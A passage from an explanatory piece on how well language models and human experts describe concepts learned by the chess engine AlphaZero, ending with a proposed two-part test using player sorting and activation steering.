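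Leading language models averaged 3% to 17% when asked directly. The best reached 29.6% with a method that first builds a collection of generally useful features. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 61% of the time, barely distinguishable from chance. Press and Golubev state that the test measures whether an explanation is true of chess positions, not whether it matches the engine's internal reasoning.

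A convincing test of whether a written description captures one of AlphaZero's concepts would need two parts. First, researchers would give the description to strong players who had never seen the prototypes and ask them to sort new positions, including pairs that differ only in a detail such as whether a pawn is on h6 or h7. If their answers matched AlphaZero's direction for the concept much better than those of players without the description, the description would have captured the grouping. Second, researchers would strengthen that direction inside the network, as Schut and colleagues did for human concepts, and check whether AlphaZero played the kind of move that the description predicts.
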